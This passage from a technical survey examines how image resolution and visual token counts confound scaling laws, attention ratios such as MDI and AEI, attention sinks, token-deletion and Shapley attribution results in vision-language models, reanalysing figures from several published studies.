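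The larger image still contains far more detail, so accuracy improves while the token count barely changes. A formula with no term for detail can only fit that improvement through the small change in tokens, which requires a very large exponent. On V* Bench, the largest average token count was about 1.067 times the smallest. With β = 10, that 6.7% increase nearly halves the token term, because 1.067¹⁰ ≈ 1.9. Averaging the token counts over each benchmark makes the problem worse. With each question's own count, the InternVL exponents no longer reached the upper limit, though β remained larger than α in every InternVL group.

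They tested the role of detail directly by replacing R with "effective pixels", the smaller of the resized image's area and the area of the grid the software fits it to. Enlarging a small image therefore doesn't count as adding detail. On V* Bench, the share of variation explained rose from 51–59% to 94–96% for the three InternVL series, barely changed for Qwen2.5-VL, and fell from 96% to 91% for Qwen3-VL. For InternVL, adding the token count back to the formula explained almost no more of the variation, and they couldn't separate its effect from that of effective pixels with this data.

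For Qwen, pixels and tokens rise together in the main experiment, so β = 0.17 describes their joint effect. The largest size is a partial exception because resizing enlarged the many MME-RealWorld images that are smaller than 2,048 pixels. Differences in N also reflect more than the size of the language model, since larger models in the same series often have a different encoder and training.

### What the law says about the floor and the budget

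Zhao and colleagues found that about 31% of question and model-series pairs had an average accuracy below 20% across all sizes. Reasoning tasks had a higher average floor than perception tasks (0.155 against 0.073), but a minority of tasks accounts for the difference, and the median floor was close to zero in both groups. Among individual skills, the average floor was 0.001 for reading text and 0.432 for recognising an object's attributes. These floors describe already-trained models given different inputs, so a model trained on larger images might answer some of the questions that these models miss at every size.

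The study also uses the law to divide a computing budget between a larger language model and more visual tokens. Its cost formula has the form C = κNᵖRᵠ, with fitted values of p = 1.00 and q = 0.77. As the budget grows, the best choices change at the rates

$$N^*\propto C^{\,\beta/(p\beta+q\alpha)},\qquad R^*\propto C^{\,\alpha/(p\beta+q\alpha)}.$$

A large β means that a few more tokens remove nearly all the error that tokens can remove, so the rest of the budget goes to the language model. With the median exponents, doubling the budget would raise N by about 96% and R by 3% for InternVL, and N by 21% and R by 93% for Qwen.

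The InternVL advice depends on an exponent that mostly reflects unmeasured detail. The researchers caution that the rates apply to the range of settings they tested and are not fixed properties of the two designs. The law is more dependable for choosing among settings similar to those measured. The researchers left out one model size and one image size, fitted the law to the rest, and used it to choose among the omitted configurations. On average, the chosen configuration's error was 0.76 percentage points higher than that of the best option within the budget.

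### More tokens with and without more detail

An appendix to the study varies the number of tokens more directly. The researchers kept the images at their original size and varied the software limit from 1 to 36 tiles for InternVL3.5-8B and from 64 to 16,384 tokens for Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives the gain in accuracy from the lowest limit to the highest. An asterisk marks gains that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

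| Benchmark | Questions | InternVL3.5-8B, gain in points | Qwen3-VL-8B, gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR-Bench | 100 | 14.0 | 30.0* |
| MME-RealWorld | 100 | 7.0 | 17.0* |
| TreeBench | 100 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| V* Bench | 191 | 30.4* | 42.4* |

InternVL's gain on V* Bench shows that it matters which setting the experimenter changes. Resizing the image hardly affects this model's token count, but raising the tile limit greatly increases it. The gains also contrast with the losses of LLaVA's small model above its training setting. That model had never processed more than four tiles, whereas InternVL and Qwen were trained on images that varied much more in size, and the benchmarks also differ.

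The tile limit in this experiment controls both the number of visual tokens and how much the software shrinks the image, although the researchers describe the experiment as varying only the token count. With one tile, InternVL's encoder receives a 448 × 448 version of a picture that may be more than 2,000 pixels wide. Raising the limit therefore preserves more of the picture's detail as well as adding tokens.

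A further experiment separates the two. The researchers shrank each image to a longer side of 1,024 or 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original dimensions and ran InternVL3.5-8B at the same seven tile limits. They confirmed that the sharp and blurred versions had identical token counts for all 3,437 combinations of question and limit. The V* Bench results for the sharpest and most blurred images were as follows:

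| Source image | Accuracy with 1 tile | Accuracy with up to 36 tiles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.4% | 83.8% | 30.4 |
| Shrunk to 224 pixels and restored | 46.1% | 52.9% | 6.8 |

A single 448-pixel tile can hold all the detail in an image enlarged from 224 pixels wide, so the second row measures the effect of adding tokens without adding detail, which is about 7 points. The other 24 points of the gain in the first row appeared only when the extra tiles also added detail. With the limit at 36 tiles, scores were higher on the original images than on the most blurred ones by 31 points on V* Bench, 19 on HR-Bench and 14 on MME-RealWorld. They were also 8 points higher on TreeBench, but that difference was not statistically significant.

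This separates detail from token count more directly than the other inference-only studies here, and it agrees with the two-resize experiment in *Loud and Clear*, where detail and token count each helped when the other was held fixed. However, InternVL was not trained for this purpose, and its training data probably contains few strongly enlarged, blurry images. A model trained on such images might benefit more from the additional tokens, or learn to ignore them.

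### Image size in a study of distractors

Image size can also change in an experiment about something else. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant objects mislead models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They used an image generator to add one to four objects, such as a birdcage next to a dog, to 4,050 photographs that each had one main object. More distractors lowered accuracy without making the reasoning much longer.

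The original photographs measure 224 × 224 pixels and the edited ones 1,024 × 1,024. Each Qwen3-VL token covers 32 × 32 pixels, so an original gives 49 tokens (7 × 7), or 64 if the software first enlarges it to a minimum size, and an edited image gives 1,024 (32 × 32). Adding the first distractor therefore multiplies the number of visual tokens by at least 16. The generator may also have added texture that the original lacked.

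The edited images are all the same size, so image size can't explain differences in accuracy among them. Bae and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling as the number of distractors rose from one to four. With four distractors, accuracy fell most when the objects were associated with a wrong answer, and little or not at all when they were associated with the right one.

The geometry problems in the same study have a related confound. The researchers left each diagram unchanged, attached a blank area to its right and placed the distractors there, so adding the first distractor also enlarged the image. Each further distractor had a notably smaller effect. Testing the diagrams with the blank area but no distractors would show how much of the first distractor's effect comes from the larger image.

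The edited photographs also limit what a test of token count can show. Enlarging one from 1,024 to 2,048 pixels would raise Qwen3-VL's count from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens without adding any detail, and enlarging an original beyond 224 pixels would add none either. If the measured counts differ from these, the software may have resized the images again, or the researchers may have counted patches before merging.

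## Comparing attention to the image when token counts differ

Adding visual tokens changes the shares of attention in the language model even if every token keeps the same score. Besides attention mass and per-token attention, researchers use three measures that account for token counts.

### Five measures of the same weights

Suppose the language model reads T text tokens and V visual tokens. Let A_T and A_V be the attention masses of the text and the image, scaled so that they add up to one. Per-token attention is A_T/T for the text and A_V/V for the image. Enrichment divides a group's attention mass by its share of the tokens, which is the mass it would receive if every token had equal weight. For the image it is

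$$E_V = \frac{A_V}{V/(T+V)}.$$

A value below 1 means that the image receives less attention than its number of tokens would lead us to expect.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, introduced two further measures. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) divides the per-token attention of the text by that of the image:

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T/T}{A_V/V}.$$

An MDI of 10 means that the average text token receives ten times as much attention as the average visual token. The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides the text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

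$$\text{AEI} = \frac{A_T}{T/(T+V)}.$$

AEI is therefore the enrichment of the text, and MDI equals AEI divided by the enrichment of the image.

The table gives all five measures for a question of 100 text tokens, with 576 visual tokens (LLaVA-1.5) and with 2,880 (LLaVA-NeXT's nominal maximum). In the first two rows, every token has the same attention score. In the last two rows, each text token has ten times the attention weight of each visual token.

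| Weight of a text token | Visual tokens | Image mass | Attention per visual token | Image enrichment | MDI | AEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a visual token | 576 | 85.2% | 0.148% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Same as a visual token | 2,880 | 96.6% | 0.034% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ten times a visual token | 576 | 36.5% | 0.063% | 0.43 | 10 | 4.29 |
| Ten times a visual token | 2,880 | 74.2% | 0.026% | 0.77 | 10 | 7.68 |

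The last two rows have the same relative weights for text and visual tokens and differ only in the number of visual tokens. Image mass doubles, attention per visual token falls by 59%, AEI rises by 79%, and only MDI stays constant.

AEI also has a ceiling that depends on the token count. It is highest when the text receives all the attention, so that A_T = 1, which gives

$$\text{AEI}_{\max} = \frac{T+V}{T}.$$

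MDI has no ceiling, but for 100 text tokens AEI cannot exceed 6.76 with 576 visual tokens or 29.8 with 2,880. The AEI of 7.68 in the last row is thus higher than any model could score with 576 visual tokens, even one that ignored the image. An AEI of 5 means that the text receives 74% of the attention in the shorter sequence and 17% in the longer one. The ceiling on image enrichment falls as the number of visual tokens grows, from 1.17 with 576 to 1.03 with 2,880, so image enrichment can never rise far above 1 when most of the tokens are visual.

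Wu and colleagues present MDI as a measure of dominance and AEI as a measure of efficiency, but both depend only on A_T and the two token counts, so for a given input they rise and fall together.

### What happens when the image tokens are duplicated

MDI stayed constant in the table because each row describes a single set of weights. The argument below, which is arithmetic rather than a published finding, derives this from the attention formula and then shows where it fails.

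Take one attention head and one query, meaning the token whose attention weights the head is computing. Let S_T be the sum of exp(s) over the text tokens, where s is a token's attention score, and let S_V be the same sum over the visual tokens. Now replace each visual token with r copies that all have the original score. The sum over visual tokens becomes rS_V, so the image mass becomes

$$A_V(r) = \frac{rS_V}{S_T + rS_V},$$

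which grows with r. For MDI, the denominators of A_T and A_V are equal and cancel, and so does r:

$$\text{MDI}(r) = \frac{S_T/T}{rS_V/(rV)} = \frac{S_T/T}{S_V/V}.$$

Duplication raises the image's total attention but leaves MDI unchanged. Any other tokens, such as words the model has already written, also cancel out of the calculation.

Published values rarely describe a single head, though. Wu and colleagues average the attention weights over all heads before taking the ratio. Suppose the input has 100 text tokens and 100 image tokens, and a layer has two heads that give the image 90% and 10% of their attention. The table shows what happens when each image token becomes ten.

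| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Heads averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image mass, 100 image tokens | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| MDI, 100 image tokens | 0.11 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Image mass, 1,000 image tokens | 0.989 | 0.526 | 0.758 |
| MDI, 1,000 image tokens | 0.11 | 9.0 | 3.2 |

The averaged MDI rises from 1.0 to about 3.2, although each head's relative weighting of image and text tokens is unchanged. Head 1 already gave the image 90% of its attention, so that share could barely grow. The average image share therefore rose by only half while the number of image tokens rose tenfold, and the average attention per image token fell more steeply than the average per text token.

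At fixed scores, duplication raises the averaged MDI whenever the heads differ in their preferences. The increase is at most r-fold, because the image mass can't fall and the token count is multiplied by r. Averaging attention over layers, questions or generated words before taking the ratio has the same effect. Computing MDI for each head and then taking the geometric mean avoids this increase. In the example, the geometric mean of 0.11 and 9.0 is 1 both before and after duplication.

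In a real model, the attention scores don't stay fixed when tokens are duplicated. The copies get new position codes, and from the second layer onward every token has already drawn on a longer sequence. A rise in the averaged MDI after duplication may come from a change in the scores, from the averaging or from both, and we can't determine which from the published average.

### Text dominance and the dilution account

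In *When Language Overrules* (August 2025, later revised), Wu and colleagues argue that models with image, video, audio or other non-text inputs rely too heavily on text. They name dilution as a main cause: non-text inputs take up many redundant tokens, so each token receives little attention. For images they used MMMU-Pro, which leaves out questions a model can answer from the text alone. The revised paper reports an MDI in the last two layers of 15.63 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 33.10 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

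The first version suggested that Qwen's more integrated way of combining image and text made text more dominant. But the models compared also differ in their number of visual tokens, and their order is reversed when they are ranked by the attention masses in the paper's appendix. The table combines those masses with the published MDI values, and its middle three rows are calculated from them.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
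|---|---|---|
| Image mass | 28.4% | 54.4% |
| Text mass divided by image mass | 2.5 | 0.84 |
| Visual tokens per text token | 6.2 | 39.5 |
| Image enrichment | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| MDI | 15.63 | 33.10 |

Qwen2.5-VL attends to the image more than LLaVA-1.5 does, by both mass and enrichment. Its MDI is higher only because it has over six times as many visual tokens per text token. The calculated shares also give LLaVA-1.5 an AEI of about 5.2, but the paper lists 3.36, so at least one of the published figures is wrong or was averaged differently.

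The token count for Qwen2.5-VL is also doubtful. Wu and colleagues give it as exactly 3,584 for both images and video, even though they describe a limit on image size. Qwen2.5-VL's count varies from image to image, so the averages for images and video are unlikely to be the same whole number. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 3,584 is also the length of the vector that represents each token, so the analysis software may have read the wrong dimension of the data. MDI is proportional to the number of visual tokens when the attention masses stay the same. If the images averaged fewer than about 1,690 tokens, equivalent to 1.3 million pixels, Qwen2.5-VL's MDI would be lower than LLaVA-1.5's.

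Dilution also can't explain how MDI changes with depth. In the first version, LLaVA-1.5's MDI rises from 1.58 in the first two layers to 10.23 in the middle two and 17.37 in the last two, even though every layer receives the same 576 visual tokens.

Wu and colleagues tested dilution more directly by repeating the non-text tokens five and ten times while keeping the text the same. They did this for audio, time series and graphs, but not for images. These are the late-layer results from the first version:

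| Input and model | MDI, original | MDI, five copies | MDI, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
| Time series, ChatTS-14B | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
| Graphs, GraphGPT-7B | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

They conclude that a model's relative focus on text grows as non-text tokens multiply. Averaging over heads could produce all but one of these increases even if the scores stayed fixed, though this doesn't prove that it did. The exception is audio with five copies, where MDI rose 5.8-fold, more than averaging alone allows. MDI values for individual heads would show whether averaging caused the other increases.

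The two indices together also reveal what happened to the total attention. Eliminating the token counts from their definitions gives

$$A_T = \frac{\text{MDI}-\text{AEI}}{\text{MDI}-1}.$$

The AEI values for the time series are 1.37, 3.03 and 5.13. From these, the formula puts the text's share of attention at 85% before replication, 75% with five copies and 73% with ten. The token shares implied by the same figures match fivefold and tenfold replication almost exactly, which suggests that the calculation is sound here. Tenfold replication therefore raised the time series' total share of attention from 15% to 27%, while the average attention per time-series token fell. Similarly, VideoLLaMA3-7B has a late-layer MDI of 157.53, the highest in the first version's main results, and an AEI of 76.26, which together imply that the video still received about 48% of the attention.

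Other rows fail this check. For Qwen2.5-VL's first two layers, the first version lists an MDI of 2.26 and an AEI of 14.24, from which the formula gives a negative share of attention. When AEI is above 1, MDI must be larger than AEI, and averaging over questions can't account for a gap of this size. A trade-off between efficiency and control isn't possible within one model and one set of inputs, but Wu and colleagues interpreted Qwen's falling AEI and rising MDI as one.

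### What pruning does to the index

Wu and colleagues propose removing visual tokens as a remedy, keeping only those that receive the most attention from the image encoder's summary vector. In the revised paper, this method lowers LLaVA-1.5's late-layer MDI from 15.63 to 3.46, while dropping tokens at random lowers it to 3.49.

The two results are nearly the same, so the drop in MDI depends on how many tokens remain and hardly at all on which ones, which supports the view that token count drives the index. Within one head at fixed scores, though, random deletion would leave MDI unchanged on average, just as duplication does. Averaging over heads can explain a large part of the drop. The first version reported 3.39 with 75% of the tokens removed. If both methods removed that share, averaging could lower MDI by at most a factor of four. MDI fell by a factor of 4.5, so the scores of the remaining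 tokens probably changed too.

The first version lists the same late-layer MDI (3.39) and AEI (1.64) for 75% and 95% removal, but a lower MDI of 1.84 at 90%. One of the identical pairs is probably a copying mistake.

A lower MDI also doesn't mean that the model uses the image better. In a test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions from the MVBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues kept half of the video tokens, choosing them at random or by how much attention they received.

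| Video tokens kept | Late-layer MDI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 523.83 | 61% |
| Half, most attended | 271.68 | 64% |
| Half, random | 313.70 | 58% |

Both selections lowered MDI by at least 40%, but keeping the most attended tokens raised accuracy by three points, while random selection lowered it by three. If a more balanced MDI were what improved accuracy, random selection should have improved it too. Keeping the most attended tokens also lowers MDI partly by construction, because it removes the tokens that pull the average down. In a separate test on 500 image questions, accuracy was 73.4% with every visual token. With 75% of them removed, it was 73.6% under informed selection and 70.6% under random dropping. The paper gives no error bars, and the three-point gap between the two methods amounts to 15 answers.

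Dilution explains why attention per token falls when an input takes up more tokens, so any comparison between models must control for token count. It leaves open why text tokens score higher than visual ones to begin with, why the gap widens in later layers and whether the gap reduces accuracy. It also hasn't been tested on images. Replicating image tokens would be a poor substitute for raising the resolution, because duplicated tokens don't add the detail that a sharper image does. The revised paper acknowledges some of these limits, cautioning that attention measures don't establish cause, that replication may have its own confounds and that its comparisons between models are observational.

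### When the answer itself adds tokens

Token counts can also change while a model answers. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In an example from Vision-R1, as the reasoning grew longer, the share of attention on visual tokens fell until it was negligible. The researchers call this visual forgetting and suggest that it explains why long reasoning leads to mistakes about the image.

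Part of the decline in attention to the image comes from the text getting longer. If every token has the same attention score, an image with 576 visual tokens and a 100-token question receives 85% of the attention at the start of the answer. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it receives 34%, even though the model still scores every token equally. Inserting the image a second time, one of the remedies that Tian and colleagues tried, would raise the share to 51% by adding visual tokens. Their measure rose sharply after each insertion, but the added tokens made some rise inevitable.

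Their other remedy provides better evidence. At the same four points in the reasoning, they inserted a short instruction such as "I need to see the image", which adds a few text tokens and no visual ones. Visual attention again rose sharply, even though the change in token count alone would have lowered it slightly. The original decline to almost nothing is also steeper than equal scores would predict. Both results suggest that the model's scores change as it reasons. Reporting MDI or enrichment alongside the share would show how much of the decline remains after accounting for the length of the text.

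Repeating the image also improved accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. This suggests that access to the image helps late in a long answer. It doesn't show that attention share is the reason, because the repeated image is also much closer to the words the model is writing.

### Attention sinks

The measures so far treat all tokens in a group alike. But a few tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the attention regardless of their content. The most familiar one in language models is the start-of-sequence token.

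A single sink can produce a high MDI. Suppose the 100 text tokens include a start marker that takes 60% of the attention, and the other tokens share the remaining 40% equally. With 576 visual tokens, MDI is then 11.1, even though every other text token receives as much attention as each visual token. If the marker still takes 60% when the image has 2,880 tokens, MDI rises to 45.7. If the marker's score stays fixed instead, its share drops to 25% and MDI remains at 11.1. Wu and colleagues define MDI over text and non-text tokens, with no separate category for sinks, so any start marker counted as text would raise their values.

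Sinks also occur in image encoders. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bifocal*, describe them as a few patches with abnormally large vectors, mostly on background with little information. Attention from the encoder's summary vector partly follows the size of a patch's vector instead of its content, so pruning methods that rank patches by this attention, including the one Wu and colleagues used, may keep empty background. Yin and colleagues estimate how much of the attention vector size explains, subtract it, and use the rest as a map of what matters in the image.

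Tiling could add to the problem. When a picture is cut into four tiles with a thumbnail, the encoder processes five images instead of one, and such patches could form in each. If the language model also attends strongly to the resulting tokens, the image's attention mass could rise with the number of tiles for reasons unrelated to detail. A study could check this by looking at which parts of the image are covered by the few visual tokens that receive the most attention.

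The usual correction is to zero out attention to the start marker and rescale the rest to add up to one. In the example above, this brings MDI back to 1, but it also discards information about how active a head is. A head that puts 99% of its attention on the start marker contributes little from either the image or the text, yet rescaling turns its remaining 1% into 100%. Reporting the start marker's share as a third category, next to text and image, keeps that information.

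### Reporting mass and enrichment together

*EWAM* (2026) shows how mass and enrichment can complement each other. It describes a model that controls robots rather than one that answers questions about pictures, but the measurement problem is the same. When the model computes an action, it can attend to several groups of tokens, including 120 for the current image and 240 for its own prediction of future video frames. The researchers wanted to find the layer where attention moves from the current image to the predicted future. Because the future frames have twice as many tokens, they could receive more attention mass even if each token received no more attention than a current-image token.

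| Layers | Mass, current image | Mass, future frames | Enrichment, current image | Enrichment, future frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 36.8% | 9.6% | 1.74 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 21.5% | 21.2% | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 13.4% | 24.9% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 14 | 11.1% | 29.0% | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 16–29 | 1.3% | 11.8% | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The future frames overtake the current image at layer 13 by mass and at layer 14 by enrichment. The researchers repeated the comparison on 50 tasks and found the shift in all 50 by mass and in 49 by enrichment. Reporting both measures lets readers check that the difference in token counts can't have produced the finding, since it barely changes from one measure to the other.

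However, enrichment is a poor guide to importance. For the future frames it never exceeds 0.69 in the table, which means they receive less attention than they would under a uniform baseline. Yet when the researchers blocked attention to those tokens in layers 10 to 19, the robot's success rate fell from 92.80% to 3.55%.

The ceiling on enrichment also differs between groups. Of the model's roughly 570 tokens, 21 represent actions, so enrichment can reach about 27 for the action tokens but only 2.4 for the future frames. The same value therefore means different things for different groups. This matters little in *EWAM*, because each group except the text has the same number of tokens in every task. In a study of image resolution, the number of visual tokens changes, and the baseline and ceiling change with it, so a model's enrichment at one resolution isn't directly comparable with its enrichment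 at another. *EWAM* also combines all the heads before calculating either measure, so the averaging effect remains possible in both.

### Looking only at the thumbnail

Another option for a tiling model is to ignore the tiles and analyse only the tokens from the view of the full image, because their number never changes. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* with LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, which uses AnyRes. They edited photographs to replace an object with others that fit the scene to varying degrees, such as a large piece of ham in place of an office laptop, and asked the model to name the object. For each layer, they divided the attention on the object by the attention on the rest of the picture.

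With a two-by-two grid of tiles, the view of the whole image supplies 729 of up to 3,645 visual tokens. This view has the same size and position grid for every picture, so a given area of it always covers the same number of tokens, however many tiles the software makes. An object received more attention when the model named it correctly, with a peak in layers 7 to 15. Objects that fitted the scene poorly received more attention than objects that fitted well.

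Even when only the thumbnail's attention is counted, the tile tokens are still in the sum that divides the attention, so the thumbnail's total falls as tiles are added. Merlo and colleagues avoid this by using a ratio between two parts of the thumbnail, in which the shared sum cancels, as it does in MDI. The ratio also makes their correction for the start marker unnecessary, because the correction rescales both parts equally for each generated token. However, they average over heads before taking the ratio, so the number of tile tokens can still affect it indirectly. If extra tiles draw attention away from the thumbnail mainly in certain heads, those heads count for less in the average.

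The ratio also depends on the object's size. If every image token received equal attention, the ratio would be 0.11 for an object covering 10% of the picture and 0.05 for one covering 5%. Merlo and colleagues found lower ratios on a second set of photographs, called VISIONS, and suggest the objects' relative size as one possible reason. Dividing each part's attention by its number of tokens would correct for object size. Comparisons between versions of the same photograph are safer, since each replacement occupies roughly the same place as the original object and has a similar real-world size.

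Counting only thumbnail tokens also discards the sharpest copies of the object. LLaVA-OneVision receives every object at least twice, once in the thumbnail and once in the tiles, and it may use the thumbnail to recognise the scene and the tiles to identify the object. Suppose one object's thumbnail tokens receive 4% of the attention and its tile tokens 6%, while a different object in the same place receives 2% and 10%. Thumbnail attention is half as high for the second object, but total attention is higher, at 12% rather than 10%. Because the coordinates of the object and the tile grid are known, researchers can locate the object's tokens in each copy and report the two figures separately.

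## Comparing attribution, token deletion and layer-by-layer findings across models

Attention figures show how much a model attends to each part of the image, but its answer may not depend on the parts that receive the most attention. To test this, researchers delete or mask part of the image and measure how the answer changes. They compare successive layers to find where in the network the processing happens. The number of visual tokens affects these methods, so two models can give different results for reasons unrelated to how they process images.

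### Deleting by count, by share and by area

Suppose an object covers 5% of a square picture. In LLaVA-1.5, about 29 of the 576 tokens cover the object. In LLaVA-NeXT with a full two-by-two grid, about 115 of the 2,304 tile tokens and 29 of the 576 thumbnail tokens cover it, for a total of 144.

An experimenter could delete a fixed number of the object's tokens, a fixed share of all tokens, or every token that covers the object's area:

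| Deletion rule | Deleted in LLaVA-1.5 | Deleted in LLaVA-NeXT | Object tokens left in LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of the object's tokens | 29 | 29 | 115 |
| 5% of all tokens, taken from the object | 29 | 144 | 0 |
| The object's area, in the tiles only | 29 | 115 | 29, all in the thumbnail |
| The object's area, in tiles and thumbnail | 29 | 144 | 0 |

Every deletion rule removes the same 29 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, so a researcher who works only with that model doesn't have to choose a rule. In LLaVA-NeXT, between none and four fifths of the object's tokens remain, depending on the rule.

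Deleting all 115 tile tokens leaves LLaVA-NeXT with the thumbnail tokens, which show the object at the same scale as in LLaVA-1.5's input. LLaVA-NeXT therefore loses only its extra detail and keeps about as much information on the object as LLaVA-1.5 had before any deletion. If LLaVA-NeXT still names the object after the deletion and LLaVA-1.5 doesn't, that isn't evidence that LLaVA-NeXT depends less on object tokens.

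The area that a fixed share of tokens covers also depends on where the tokens come from. The 144 tokens cover 6.25% of the picture if they all come from the tiles and 25% if they all come from the thumbnail.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested object tokens in LLaVA-1.5. They used photographs with one small object, which covered 12.6 tokens on average, and replaced each of these tokens with an average vector computed from 50,000 other images. Unlike deletion, this keeps the sequence at full length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

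| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the image | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and a one-token border | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Highest attribution scores | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of over 70% when object tokens are removed, but the drop is that large only when the tokens bordering the object are removed too. Removing the object's own tokens alone loses at most a third of the answers. Location matters, because replacing 33 tokens on and around the object did more damage than replacing 40 tokens chosen by a gradient-based attribution method, and far more than replacing 40 at random. The bordering tokens may matter because the encoder has already spread information about the object to them.

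The description and yes/no scores for the object and attribution rows are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests they come from about 39 images, although the filtered dataset has 4,318. With so few images, a score of 72% has a standard error of about seven points. The same ordering appears in LLaVA-Phi, a related model whose scores seem to come from hundreds of images.

A one-token border also covers a different share of the picture in each model. In the 5% example, the object is about 5.4 tokens wide in LLaVA-1.5, and the border enlarges the replaced area from 5% of the picture to 9.4%. In LLaVA-NeXT's tiles, the object is 10.7 tokens wide, and the border enlarges the area only to 7%. Repeating the procedure unchanged on LLaVA-NeXT would therefore remove less of the object's surroundings. If the procedure covered only the tiles, it would also leave the thumbnail copy in place.

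### Shapley scores and the choice of units

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a result among the units that produced it. For a vision-language model, the units are words and pieces of the image. The method reveals them one at a time, in every possible order, and the value φ of a unit is the average change in the model's output when that unit appears. MM-SHAP, a score for comparing modalities, adds up the absolute values on each side:

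$$\text{image share} = \frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}.$$

The number of pieces the experimenter cuts the image into can determine the score. For example, suppose two artificial models each take a one-word question and an image of n pieces, and output 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Model A is correct only when it receives the word and every piece of the image, while model B is correct whenever it receives the word and at least one piece.

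In model A, all n + 1 units are equally necessary, so each has a value of 1/(n + 1) and the image's share is n/(n + 1). In model B, the word completes the answer unless it comes first in the order, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). So the word's value is n/(n + 1), which leaves 1/(n + 1) for the whole image.

| Pieces of the image | Image share, model A | Image share, model B |
|---|---|---|
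| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 16 | 94% | 6% |
| 576 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Neither model changes from row to row. The row with two pieces resembles a tiling model that receives an object in both a tile and the thumbnail. If either copy is enough and the experimenter masks them separately, the image's share falls from a half to a third, even though the model depends on the image just as much.

Taking absolute values can also raise an image's total when the image is divided more finely. If a piece worth +0.2 consists of halves worth +0.5 and −0.3, cutting it in two raises its contribution from 0.2 to 0.8. With hundreds of units, researchers must also estimate the values from a sample of orders, and random errors tend to inflate absolute values. Scores for two models are therefore comparable only if researchers mask the same regions of the original picture for both, instead of each model's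 own tokens.

### Masks applied to the original picture

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask of this kind. Its method searches for a heatmap of the pixels that matter most to an answer. Each trial mask blurs part of the original image before any cropping or encoding, so the same region is blurred in the thumbnail, the tiles and every encoder's input. A given mask therefore covers the same area of the picture in every model.

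They compared their method with three others on two measures. For the deletion score, they removed pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the answer's probability fell. A faster fall gives a lower score, which is better. For the insertion score, they restored pixels to a blurred image, and a higher score is better. They scaled both scores to each model's range between the original and the blurred image. The table shows results on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP confuses.

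| Method | LLaVA-1.5, deletion | LLaVA-1.5, insertion | LLaVA-OneVision, deletion | LLaVA-OneVision, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.501 |
| T-MM | 0.778 | 0.418 | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| IIA | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.576 | 0.551 |
| Pixel mask | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.305 | 0.778 |

IIA, which works from a transformer's internal features, nearly matches the pixel mask on LLaVA-1.5 but scores far below it on LLaVA-OneVision, which uses tiles. Neither IIA nor T-MM could handle Cambrian, whose four encoders include some that aren't transformers. The pixel mask worked on all three models, but its lead in the table is weaker evidence than it looks because the search for the heatmap optimises nearly the same quantities that the scores measure.

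Xing and colleagues also compared models and concluded that the vision architecture affects which parts of the image a model relies on (p = 0.0008), while the size of the language model doesn't (p = 0.121). LLaVA-OneVision's deletion score was 0.313, 0.305 and 0.304 with language models of 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and the same vision architecture. LLaVA-1.5 and Mini-Gemini, which share a language model, scored 0.366 and 0.474.

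Those last two models differ in training and in how they process images, so the gap can't be attributed to resolution. The closest test of resolution compares Mini-Gemini with its high-resolution version, which has an additional encoder, and their scores differ by only 0.004. The evidence that language-model size has no effect is also weak. Cambrian's deletion score ranged from 0.375 to 0.424 across three language models with the same encoders, and a p-value of 0.121 doesn't show that there is no effect. Two models that rely on different regions could also get the same score, because the scores measure how quickly an answer collapses.

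The size of a pixel mask still has to suit the model's patch size. In the street photograph from the first section, one LLaVA-1.5 patch covers 56 × 56 original pixels, so a mask 20 pixels wide would blur only part of a patch. The same mask would be larger than a whole patch in a native-resolution model.

### Removing all image tokens after a given layer

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed every visual token after a chosen layer. The text tokens can draw on the image up to that layer. After it, the model has to finish its answer using only the image information the text tokens have already absorbed.

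They ran LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL on the same images from BLINK, a benchmark of visual questions, and moved the cut from early layers to late ones. As the cut moved later, LLaVA recovered most and InternVL least, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to early removal in InternVL. Several other differences could produce the same ordering:

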